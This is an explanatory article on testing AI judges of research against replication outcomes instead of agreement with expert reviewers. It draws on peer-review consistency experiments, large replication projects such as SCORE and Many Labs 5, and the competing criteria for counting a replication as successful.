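# Using replication outcomes to test whether AI judges research better than expert reviewers

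## Why test a judge of research against replication outcomes instead of against reviewers?

Peer review is the main check on research before publication. A journal or conference sends a manuscript to several experts in the field, and these peer reviewers look for errors, ask for missing evidence and advise the editors whether to accept it. Peer review still lets through many findings that other researchers fail to reproduce when they repeat the studies with new data.

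AI systems now do part of the work of judging research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Other systems estimate how likely a published finding is to hold up. It is therefore useful to know how well these systems judge research, and whether they could already do so better than human reviewers.

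A judge of research here is any person, group or AI system that estimates how likely a claim is to hold up. A claim is one specific finding in a paper, stated precisely enough to test again. For example, "Students who write a revision timetable a week before an exam score higher than students who do not" is a claim, but "Planning helps students" is too vague to be one.

### How agreement with experts caps the score

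The usual way to grade an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with those of experts. This works as long as the experts know the answer. Suppose experts assess whether each of 100 claims is true, and get 75 right. A judge that gets all 100 right would score only 75%, because it would disagree with the experts on the 25 they got wrong, while a judge that copies the experts would score 100%.

Less extreme judges run into the same problem. If the experts are right about 75% of claims, a judge that is right about 90%, with mistakes independent of theirs, agrees with them on only 70%. Both are right on 67.5% of claims (0.90 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 2.5% (0.10 × 0.25). A copy of the experts that flips one answer in ten at random agrees with them on 90% of claims, although it is right about only 70%, less often than the experts.

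| Judge | Right about the claims | Agrees with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 75% |
| Right on 90%, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 70% |
| Exact copy of the experts | 75% | 100% |
| Copy that flips one answer in ten | 70% | 90% |

Medical researchers have long faced this difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, point out that this method is especially problematic when the new test is supposed to be much better than the old one. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a test on 200 patients and then made 5% of the comparison diagnoses wrong at random. The test's apparent sensitivity, the share of sick patients it picks up, fell from 97.0% to 92.9%. The paper also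 describes a rarer distortion, in which the new test looks better than it is because it and the comparison misclassify the same patients for the same reason. An AI system that has learned from human reviews could likewise make the same mistakes as the reviewers and look better than it is.

Agreement with experts can still give a lower bound on a judge's true accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that it does so under a condition, which for yes-or-no questions is that the judge is right on at least half of the claims that the experts misjudge. The perfect judge meets this condition, and its 75% agreement is indeed lower than its accuracy. The exact copy gets all of those claims wrong, so its 100% agreement doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. Checking the condition, however, requires knowing the right answers to at least some of the claims.

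Xu and colleagues recall a 1970 finding by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg that a simple statistical model trained to mimic experts' predictions could outperform the experts. One likely reason is that the model applies an expert's sensible rule more consistently than the expert does. Detecting this improvement required comparing both sets of predictions with the correct answers, because measuring the model's agreement with the experts could not have revealed it.

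### Two committees, the same papers

Different sets of experts often give different verdicts on the same paper, although the example so far has assumed a single verdict. Some of the clearest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (in computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields). Typically, at least three reviewers score each submission, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision.

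In 2014 the conference's two program chairs gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. The first committee accepted 43 papers in total, 21 of which the second rejected, and the second accepted 44, 22 of which the first rejected.

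The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%). If the committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% for random decisions. The committees therefore shared some judgment. But a judge who rejected all 882 papers would have matched a committee's verdicts about 77% of the time, as often as the other committee did.

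Only some of the splits involved a mistake. When the organisers surveyed the chairs responsible for the split papers, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. In other cases, the committees disagreed about the value of the work, or one committee missed an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had found. The design may also have exaggerated the disagreement a little, because some authors wrote detailed replies only to the committee that seemed more favourable.

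Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is personal. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's overall harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper. After they removed harshness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part had a variance of 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

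Greater consistency alone would not solve the problem. As Cortes and Lawrence note, if both committees picked papers by counting their references, they would agree perfectly and choose badly. Committees also consider novelty and importance, so even if they all agreed, their decision would not be a judgment of whether a claim is true.

Developers of AI reviewers have nevertheless treated these decisions as the correct answers. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that writes and reviews machine-learning papers, compared its reviewer with the decisions on 500 papers at ICLR, another large conference. It reported a "superhuman" F1 score of 0.57, against 0.49 for humans. F1 combines the share of a judge's acceptances that were correct with the share of accepted papers that it identified. The human figure came from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measured how well one committee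 predicts another, so a reviewer that beats it is better at predicting what a committee will decide.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a newer account of the system, again took conference decisions as "ground truth". On papers from after the model's training data ended, the AI reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 0.66, the same as the human figure. But the AI reviewer was more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees, and it was less likely than they were to reject a paper that the conference had accepted.

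An AI reviewer can agree with humans more closely than humans agree with each other. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close a reviewer's rating came to the average rating from a paper's other human reviewers, with 1 being a perfect match. Over 504 ICLR papers, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and a human reviewer 0.835. But a system that gave every paper a middling rating could also do well, because an average of several ratings tends to lie near the middle of the rating scale.

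*AppliedScientist* (2026), which includes an automated judge of review quality, holds that an automated metric for peer review is useful only if it aligns closely with human experts. That is reasonable if the aim is to write reviews that scientists find helpful, or to match the current standard at lower cost, but it cannot show whether a system has surpassed the experts. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence, which reveals far more about the content of a review than comparing accept-or-reject decisions. But the ratings are still expert opinion, so a false belief common to the whole field would go unnoticed.

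### What a replication outcome adds

In a replication, researchers test a paper's claim again with new data and record whether it held up. They can score a judge's verdict against that outcome. The outcome comes after the verdict and from new participants or measurements, so it does not depend on what anyone thought of the original paper.

In an invented study, a researcher recruits 200 students and picks half at random to write a revision timetable a week before an exam. The timetable group averages 65 marks and the other group 61. Within each group, scores typically differ from the average by about 10 marks (the standard deviation).

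The effect size is the size of the difference on a scale that allows comparison between studies. Here it is the difference of 4 marks divided by the standard deviation of 10, or 0.4. The p-value, about 0.005 here, is the probability of a difference at least this large if timetables had no effect and only chance separated the groups. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the claim is false, but that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with and on how many other comparisons the researcher tried.

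Statistical power is the chance that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. With 100 students per group and a true effect of 0.4, the power is about 80%, so about one such study in five would miss the effect. With 230 students per group, the power rises to about 99%. But power depends on the assumed effect size, and if timetables add 2 marks instead of 4, the larger study has a power of only about 57%.

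Other researchers can now check the claim in three ways. The terms have a confusing history, and the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) concedes that some of the organisation's own "Reproducibility Projects" in fact collected new data. The definitions it now recommends are as follows:

- **Reproduction** means running the same analysis on the same data. A colleague takes the 200 exam marks, repeats the calculation and sees whether the 4-mark difference comes out. It might not, for instance if the researcher had entered some marks twice.
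- **Robustness** concerns other reasonable analyses of the same data. The colleague might take the students' marks from the previous year into account. If the difference then shrinks to 1 mark, the claim depends heavily on one choice of method.
- **Replication** means testing the same claim with independent data. The colleague recruits 460 new students the following year and repeats the experiment. The usual criterion for success is a statistically significant difference in the original direction.

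A claim can pass one check and fail another. If chance put the stronger students in the timetable group, a reproduction will still match the original numbers exactly, but a replication with new students may show no difference. A robustness test can reveal that imbalance only if the original data contain some trace of it, as the previous year's marks might. A replication doesn't depend on such a trace because it uses new students and a new random split, which makes it the most useful of the three checks for grading a judge.

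Replication outcomes can also be wrong. A small replication can miss a real effect, and people still have to design the study and choose the criterion for success. But these errors distort a comparison less than errors in expert verdicts do. Suppose that 10% of replication outcomes are wrong at random. The perfect judge from the earlier example now scores 90%, and the experts, who are right about 75% of claims, score 70%. The better judge stays ahead, whereas using the experts' own verdicts as the answer key reversed the order. This assumes that errors in the outcomes are unrelated to what the experts or the judge believed.

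When no outcome is available, a judge can be given a weaker test. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes looking for answers that break simple logical rules. For example, a judge that thinks a gain of at least 3 marks is more likely than a gain of any size has made a mistake, which we can tell without running an experiment. Such checks can reveal errors, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is right, because its answers can be consistent and still wrong.

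### Better than experts at what?

People use "judging research" to mean at least three different abilities, which the timetable study separates.

To predict a replication, the judge reads the finished paper, including the 4-mark difference, the p-value and the number of students, and estimates how likely a new study is to find the difference again. Much of the skill may lie in reading statistical clues, such as a small sample or a p-value just under 0.05, so a judge could do fairly well without knowing anything about students.

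Finding errors in a paper is closer to peer reviewers' everyday work than predicting whether its findings will replicate. A careful reader might notice that the text describes 100 students per group where a table lists 93. That is a mistake whether or not the paper's main claim is true. Researchers can test how well a judge finds errors, without relying on expert verdicts, by planting them. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to insert contradictions into 257 conference papers, producing 1,164 altered versions with known errors. A high score on such a test does not show that a judge can tell true claims from false ones, since a paper free of errors can still report a fluke.

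A judge predicting a result before it is known sees only the plan of the experiment. It must predict which group will score higher, and perhaps by how much, without the statistical clues that help with replications. This requires knowledge of how students behave.

"Better than expert reviewers" needs a narrower meaning before anyone can test it. For replications, a fair reading is that the judge's probabilities are closer to the outcomes than the experts' by more than luck would explain, when both assess the same claims from the same information and state their probabilities before the outcomes are known. The choice of scoring rule matters, and so does the choice of experts, because a judge may beat the average individual and still lose to the pooled opinion of a group. Journals rarely ask reviewers for the probability that a claim will replicate, so whoever runs the comparison has to ask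 for it explicitly. A judge that won would have shown that it forecasts replications better than the experts, but it might not be any better at recognising an important idea.

The Center for Open Science is building a test like this with three American universities. The central task is for AI systems to predict replication outcomes that nobody has observed yet. Teams of human experts provide the baseline by assessing a subset of the same papers, without knowing which studies other researchers have chosen to replicate.

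## What have the large replication projects found?

Most replication outcomes available for grading a judge come from large projects in which many research teams each repeat a published study. About half of the claims these teams tested have replicated, and the effects in the new data were typically about half the original size or less.

### From published paper to recorded outcome

In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, for example, 270 contributors completed 100 replications (Open Science Collaboration, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). The organisers began with the 488 articles that three important psychology journals published in 2008. They released the articles to replication teams in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal, which left teams little room to pick studies they expected to succeed or fail. Teams took on 111 of the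 158 articles that became available and finished 100 replications before the deadline. Many of the articles that nobody took on required unusual subjects, such as macaques or people with autism, or equipment such as brain scanners.

An article often reports several experiments, so the teams needed a rule for choosing which claim to test. By default, they took the last experiment and chose one key result, which had to be a single statistical test or effect size. They chose it before collecting any data, and the original authors could suggest a different result. The chosen result was not necessarily central to the article.

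Each team then asked the original authors for their materials and wrote a protocol for collecting and analysing the new data. The original authors and other project members reviewed the protocol, and the team registered it publicly before running the study. This preregistration makes it harder for replicators to change the analysis after seeing the results. After collecting the data, the team carried out the planned analysis and wrote a report, and another analyst independently repeated the calculations. Most projects judge whether a replication succeeded by the usual criterion for statistical significance.

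Projects set different targets for the size of a replication. The target in the Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project: Health Behavior* is 90% power to detect the original effect. The timetable study, with an effect size of 0.4, would need about 130 students per group to meet it. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, aimed for 90% power to detect an effect two thirds as large as the original, which would take about 300 students per group for the timetable study. Their replications averaged 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the original studies.

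Replicators do not always recruit new participants. If the original study used one government survey, for example, a replication team can test the same claim in a different survey. Researchers call this a secondary data replication.

### The main projects compared

Besides the psychology project, several others have tested claims in particular fields. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer et al., 2016) repeated 18 experiments. The Social Sciences Replication Project tested 21 prominent findings from *Nature* and *Science*, and 8 failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues had dozens of laboratories around the world run the same protocols for 28 psychology findings, instead of assigning each finding to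 one team.

Only one of the projects compared here is outside the social and behavioural sciences. In it, cancer biologists and the Center for Open Science repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up (The New York Times, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) found that, for originally positive results, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications.

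| Project | Field | Claims tested | Replicated | Fall in average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology (2015) | Psychology | 100 | 36% | 51% |
| Experimental economics project (2016) | Economics | 18 | 61% | 34% |
| Social Sciences Replication Project (2018) | Social science | 21 | 62% | About 50% |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | Psychology | 28 | 54% | 75% |
| Cancer biology project (2021) | Laboratory biology | 50 experiments | Under half | 85% |
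| Decision-market project (2024) | Online social science experiments | 26 | 54% | 55% |
| SCORE (2026) | Six social and behavioural disciplines | 274 | 55% | 58% |
| Replicability Project: Health Behavior (interim, 2026) | Health behaviour | 41 | 46% | Awaiting final report |

Some projects used mean effect sizes and others used medians, so small differences in the last column are not informative. The replication rates are also imprecise. For the 26 online experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 73%.

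The rates also depend on which studies the organisers chose. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology's Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility* reports that about 50% of the cognitive psychology studies in the 2015 project replicated, compared with about 25% of the social psychology studies. Holzmeister and colleagues began with 41 experiments and opened a market in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated, using each contract's price as an estimate of the probability that the study would replicate. They then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 picked at random. Their 54% replication rate therefore describes a deliberately mixed group of 26 studies, not a random sample of online experiments.

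Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax compared 31 replication projects in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026). They found that rates varied widely, with no overall improvement over time and no robust link to field or journal impact.

The health behaviour project covers papers published between 2015 and 2024, which makes them more recent than those in most of the other projects. Its replicators had until 1 December 2026 to report, and the Center for Open Science plans to release all the outcomes that month. The 46% in the table comes from 41 replications that were complete when the Center used them to score a competition between AI teams, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* results.

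### SCORE

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the largest project in the table and the source of most of the outcomes used to test AI systems. It began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The New York Times traces the idea to Adam Russell, then a program manager at the agency, who imagined a kind of credit score for science that policymakers could use to see which findings were solid enough to act on. To build and check automated scores, the programme first needed many claims with known outcomes.

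*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replication outcomes for 274 claims. The programme's organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers, balanced across 62 journals and the years 2009 to 2018. Each paper had to report a positive result, backed by a statistical test on data about people or human organisations. Of these papers, 1,500 were eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and completed 164, testing several claims from some papers.

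The original sample was random, but the organisers then matched papers with teams according to the teams' availability and skills and the cost of each study. Psychology accounted for 24% of the original sample but 35% of the papers with completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. The results might therefore not apply to studies that are harder or more expensive to repeat.

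An independent editor managed the review of each protocol. The reviewers included at least one of the original authors if any agreed. They had to decide how to test the claim fairly, which did not always mean copying the original procedure. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, or it could use the current US president or the leader of the participants' country, depending on which feature of the stimulus matters for the claim.

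The replications were large enough to have a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but only 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. The replicators found no significant effect for another 98 claims and a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern for 24.

Counting by paper, with each paper weighted equally, gives a lower rate of 49.3% (80.8 successes out of 164 papers). A paper with three tested claims, two of which replicated, counts as two thirds of a success. The rate by claim is higher because papers with more tested claims tended to do better. Anyone using SCORE to grade a judge has to choose between the two ways of counting, since claims from the same paper may succeed or fail together. Both rates use statistical significance as the criterion. Across the 13 criteria the team tried, the rate by paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

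To compare effects across different studies, the team converted them to correlations where possible. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The timetable effect of 0.4 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replication effect was smaller than the original in about 80% of the papers the team could compare this way.

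Replications would likely find somewhat smaller effects even if every original researcher did careful work. A study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to reach statistical significance than one that underestimates it. SCORE selected only positive results, so its sample probably contained more overestimates than underestimates, and new data would tend to give lower values, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

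The disciplines differed little:

| Discipline | Papers replicated | Success rate by paper | Median effect, original | Median effect, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

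Education has the highest rate, but that rate is based on only 13 papers. If all six disciplines had the same underlying rate, differences as large as those in the table would often arise by chance (p = 0.76). Knowing a paper's discipline alone is therefore unlikely to help a judge much in predicting whether these claims replicate. Knowing whether the replicators collected new data would not help much either, because the success rate was 47.8% for papers tested with new data and 51.4% for those tested with existing data.

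### Who did what in SCORE

SCORE involved 865 researchers, and its organisers divided the work so that the people and systems making predictions were separate from the core team producing the outcomes. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists the main groups:

- **Replicators.** The Center for Open Science selected the claims and coordinated the replications, which volunteer teams around the world designed and carried out. It also coordinated reproductions of the original analyses.
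- **Human forecasters.** Two projects collected predictions from people. In repliCATS, based at the University of Melbourne, participants assessed claims through structured group discussion. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the company Amentum, ran prediction markets, in which participants traded on whether claims would replicate.
- **Machine teams.** Three groups built automated systems. Pennsylvania State University's Synthetic Markets was a prediction market whose traders were bots. The University of Southern California developed MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies developed A+.
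- **Robustness analysts.** The Metascience Lab at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest coordinated the robustness tests.

The Center for Open Science has since used the outcomes to test newer systems. In its public competition, launched in 2025, teams had to predict 132 SCORE outcomes in the first round and 130 in the second. Both rounds closed before SCORE published its replication results in April 2026. The third round used the 41 health behaviour outcomes.

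### Public collections of outcomes

Developers who want to train an AI system on past replications can also use collections of results from many separate studies. The best known come from the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a community of researchers. *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database*, by Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026), reports that FORRT's Replication Database (FReD) holds over 1,000 replications that contributors have coded and validated. They estimate that nobody knows whether the findings of over 95% of psychological research replicate.

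A newer collection, the FORRT Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts (FLoRA), leaves out the statistical data so that it can cover more fields and grow faster. In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler explain how they build it. Software searches two large databases of scientific papers for titles and abstracts that describe a study as a replication. A program that includes a language model then identifies the original study, the outcome, and the sentence that reports the outcome. Two people check each entry, and a project lead settles any disagreement.

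FLoRA's labels are less uniform than SCORE's. FORRT codes an outcome as successful, failed or mixed based on how the replicators describe it, so two entries with similar data could have different labels. Some replications copy the original method closely, while others test the same hypothesis in a different way. Researchers also choose which studies to repeat, perhaps because a finding is famous or because they doubt it. *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* states that the library is neither representative nor comprehensive. An AI system trained on it could learn which kinds of study attract replications, or how replicators describe their results, as well as what makes a claim replicable.

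The number of usable outcomes is also much smaller than the library's headline total. FORRT advertises more than 4,700 original findings, but many have no clear replication outcome. One count in FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* gives the following breakdown:

| Recorded outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Successful | 979 |
| Failed | 770 |
| Mixed | 586 |
| Replication with no recorded outcome | 96 |
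| No replication on record | 1,975 |

That leaves 1,749 studies with a clear success or failure. The library is still growing, and a later count lists 908 failures, including studies whose original analysis failed a reproduction. The Center for Open Science gave teams in its competition a starting set of 300 curated outcomes from FORRT's data.

The eight projects compared earlier supply about 560 outcomes, nearly half of them from SCORE. The FORRT library also includes results from large projects, so adding these 560 outcomes to its total would count some studies twice. Together, these sources contain somewhat under 2,000 studies with a clear outcome, and only a few hundred of these come from projects that chose claims systematically and reviewed the protocols in advance.

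## How far can a replication outcome be trusted as the right answer?

Most labels in these collections rest on one new study per claim. That study can miss a real effect or seem to confirm one that does not exist, so some labels are wrong.

### How a true claim fails and a false one succeeds

A true claim can fail to replicate because the new study was too small. Replicators usually choose their sample size based on the original effect, which is often an overestimate. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but the median effect they found was a correlation of only 0.10. Among the papers that allow this comparison, the median sample was 545, which gives a power of about 65% to detect a correlation of 0.10. Some of the claims behind that median effect are presumably false, so the typical effect among the true claims is probably larger than 0.10, but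 the real power was still lower than 99.6%. Teams that rely on existing data are more likely to have too small a sample, because they cannot recruit extra participants. Their median power to detect an effect three quarters the size of the original was 83.7%, compared with 94.5% for teams that collected new data.

The setting can also differ between the original study and the replication. Timetables might help at a university where few students plan their revision but do nothing at one where tutors already insist on a plan. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) gives the example of a study that depends on familiar objects. Objects familiar to people in Europe may be strange to people in Asia, so replicators who copied the materials exactly would no longer be testing the same idea. Whether a failed replication then makes the label wrong depends on how broadly the original authors worded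 their claim.

False claims rarely replicate by chance. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a replication of a non-existent effect gives a significant result one time in 20, and only half of those results point in the original direction, so 2.5% of such replications succeed.

A flaw that both studies share is harder to deal with. Suppose the students in the timetable group wrote their timetables in a session with a tutor, who also answered questions about the course. A replication that follows the same procedure will find higher marks again, however many students take part, even if the timetables did nothing. In that case, the difference in marks is replicable, but the researchers are wrong to attribute it to the timetables.

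Poor measurement can make a replication succeed when the original claim is wrong, or fail when it is right. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (Goos, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examined 77 measures, such as personality questionnaires, that appeared in both original studies and their Many Labs replications. Among measures with several questions, only 21% in the original studies and 14% in the replications came with evidence from the study itself that they measured what they were supposed to. If a questionnaire measures something else, both studies can agree on a result that means little. Replicators also modified 54.5% of the measures. In one case they cut a 48-question measure of conscientiousness to two questions, which could easily hide a real effect.

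### Thirteen definitions of success

Whether a study is labeled as successfully replicated also depends on the criterion used. SCORE's replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied.

The timetable study shows how they can disagree. The original found a difference of 4 marks with 100 students per group, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 1.2 to 6.8 marks. Suppose a replication with 230 students per group finds a difference of 1.5 marks, with an interval from −0.3 to 3.3.

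| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Timetable result | SCORE rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | Its p-value is below 0.05, in the original direction | Fails (p = 0.11) | 49.3% |
| Original effect in the replication's interval | 4 marks lies between −0.3 and 3.3 | Fails | 28.6% |
| Replication effect in the original's interval | 1.5 marks lies between 1.2 and 6.8 | Succeeds | 38.6% |
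| Small telescopes | It cannot rule out an effect that the original study had some chance of detecting | Succeeds | 69.3% |
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined give a significant result | Succeeds (2.3 marks, p = 0.004) | 74.8% |

Under the "small telescopes" criterion, a replication fails only if its data show that the true effect is smaller than the effect that would have given the original study 33% power, here about 2.2 marks. The data from 230 students per group cannot show this, so the replication passes.

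Meta-analysis gives the highest rate because it includes the original result in the evidence, and SCORE selected only original studies with positive results. If the original estimate was too large, the combined estimate will be too. Under the two criteria based on confidence intervals, a replication can fail by finding a larger effect than the original. A very precise replication can also fail even when it strongly supports the claim. With 2,300 students per group and a difference of 3 marks, the replication's interval would run from 2.4 to 3.6, which is excellent evidence that timetables help but excludes the original 4 marks.

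Part of the spread comes from differences in which papers each criterion covered. Statistical significance was the only criterion that could be applied to all 164 papers, and some others suited only 108.

When two criteria applied to the same papers, the correlations between their results ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. The highest correlation was between statistical significance and the subjective opinions of the replication teams or project coordinators, who evidently used significance to decide. Criteria based on confidence or prediction intervals agreed fairly well with each other (0.60 to 0.74) but had a median correlation of only 0.35 with the other criteria.

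Tyner and colleagues do not say which approach is best and write that reasonable people may disagree. But the methodologist Daniël Lakens (2026) argues in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* that only one of the approaches is coherent.

Significance is a practical criterion for grading a judge because it covers every claim and most projects already use it. It is also crude, because an inconclusive small study gets the same "failed" label as a large one that finds an effect of almost exactly zero. Whatever the criterion, the organisers need to choose it and tell the judges before anyone makes a prediction. On SCORE, a judge whose probabilities average 50% would be about right under the significance criterion and far too optimistic under the strictest one. Choosing the criterion afterwards also encourages selective reporting. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication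 rates* found signs that replication projects may already favour extreme figures when they report rates based on confidence intervals.

### The dispute over the 2015 psychology project

The best-known argument about wrong labels is about the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which 36% of replications succeeded. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that the project's data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

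Critics pointed out that many replications had departed from the original studies. In one original study, researchers sent a charitable appeal by post to people in Korea. The replicators sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world, and almost nobody responded. In another study, researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

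To estimate how many failures such differences would cause, Gilbert and colleagues used the first Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval 65.5% of the time. At that rate, about 34 of the 100 psychology replications would have failed even if every original claim had been true. The actual success rate of those replications on the interval criterion was 47%.

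Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), who were members of the project, replied in the same issue of *Science*. In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, they observed that random differences between laboratories should make effects larger about as often as smaller. That was true of the Many Labs comparisons, where roughly half of the misses were on the high side. In the psychology project, however, 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original. Random variation cannot explain that imbalance, and this is the most convincing point in the exchange. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, suggested that the unfaithful procedures had made the effects smaller.

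The two sides also disagreed about sample size. The Many Labs team replicated 85% of the findings by pooling the data from all its laboratories, but only 34% of the individual laboratories' results fell inside the original study's interval. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a single replication per study badly underestimates the true rate. Anderson and colleagues answered that the first Many Labs project had not chosen its findings to be representative. Pooling also helps only if there is an effect to find, and they noted that a similar pooled project, Many Labs 3, had replicated only 30% of its findings.

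Lakens (2016) thought the interval criterion had misled both sides. He called the resulting number basically impossible to interpret, because nobody has a reliable benchmark for how many replications should fail by chance.

The evidence that the replications were biased towards failure came from the original authors' opinions of the protocols. Where the authors had endorsed the protocol, 59.7% of replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% where they had not. But the second group included 18 cases in which the authors never replied and 11 in which they raised concerns. Authors who doubted their own finding might also have been slower to endorse an attempt to repeat it. To test whether the protocols were at fault, Anderson and colleagues proposed revising the disputed ones to meet the objections and running the studies again.

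Ebersole and colleagues revised the protocols for 10 of the 11 studies whose authors had raised concerns, and sent each one to a journal for peer review, in many cases by the original authors. Several laboratories then ran both the 2015 protocol and the revised one, with 13,955 participants in total. None of the 10 studies gave a significant result in the original direction with the 2015 protocol, and 2 did with the revised protocol. If the original effects had been accurate, about 9 of the 10 revised replications should have succeeded. The table gives the effects as correlations.

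| Study | Original | 2015 replication | Old protocol, rerun | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation after a conflict (the military service study) | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Attention to a Black student who hears offensive remarks | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Control over expressing racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Median of all 10 studies | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

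The reconciliation study fits Gilbert's account best. The revised version replaced the honeymoon with a dispute between roommates, and the effect became significant, though it was 67% smaller than the original. The study of racial attitudes counts against that account. Gilbert and colleagues had complained that the replicators tested an American finding on Italians, but the effect was weaker with Americans than with Italians, and it was in the wrong direction. Across all 10 studies, the revisions raised the average correlation by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis.

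The study of attention to a Black student shows how a single label can mislead. In the original study, white students at Stanford watched a video of Stanford students discussing admissions. In 2015 the replicators showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam, which Gilbert and colleagues considered an obviously unfair test. The original authors worried that participants might be unfamiliar with affirmative action, the subject of the offensive remarks, so Ebersole and colleagues began the revised protocol with a video about it. The effect was no larger than with the old protocol. None of the three replications in the table was significant, so each would be labeled "failed", but all three found a modest effect in the original direction. Combined with the original, they give fairly strong evidence for the effect (p = 0.0004). Most likely, the effect is real but weaker than the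 original study reported, and each replication was too small to detect it.

Nine of the 10 studies had failed to replicate in 2015. *Many Labs 5* makes it unlikely that bad protocols caused most of those failures, even though they were among the failures that bad protocols seemed most likely to explain. It cannot show that expert advice on protocols is useless, because several of the 10 findings may be false, and revising a protocol won't make a false finding replicate.

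### The best score a perfect judge could get

Errors in the labels limit any judge's score. Suppose that half of a set of claims are true, that replications detect a true effect 90% of the time, and that false claims replicate 2.5% of the time. A judge that knows which claims are true would predict success for those and failure for the rest. Its predictions would match the outcomes for 90% of the true claims and 97.5% of the false ones, or about 94% overall.

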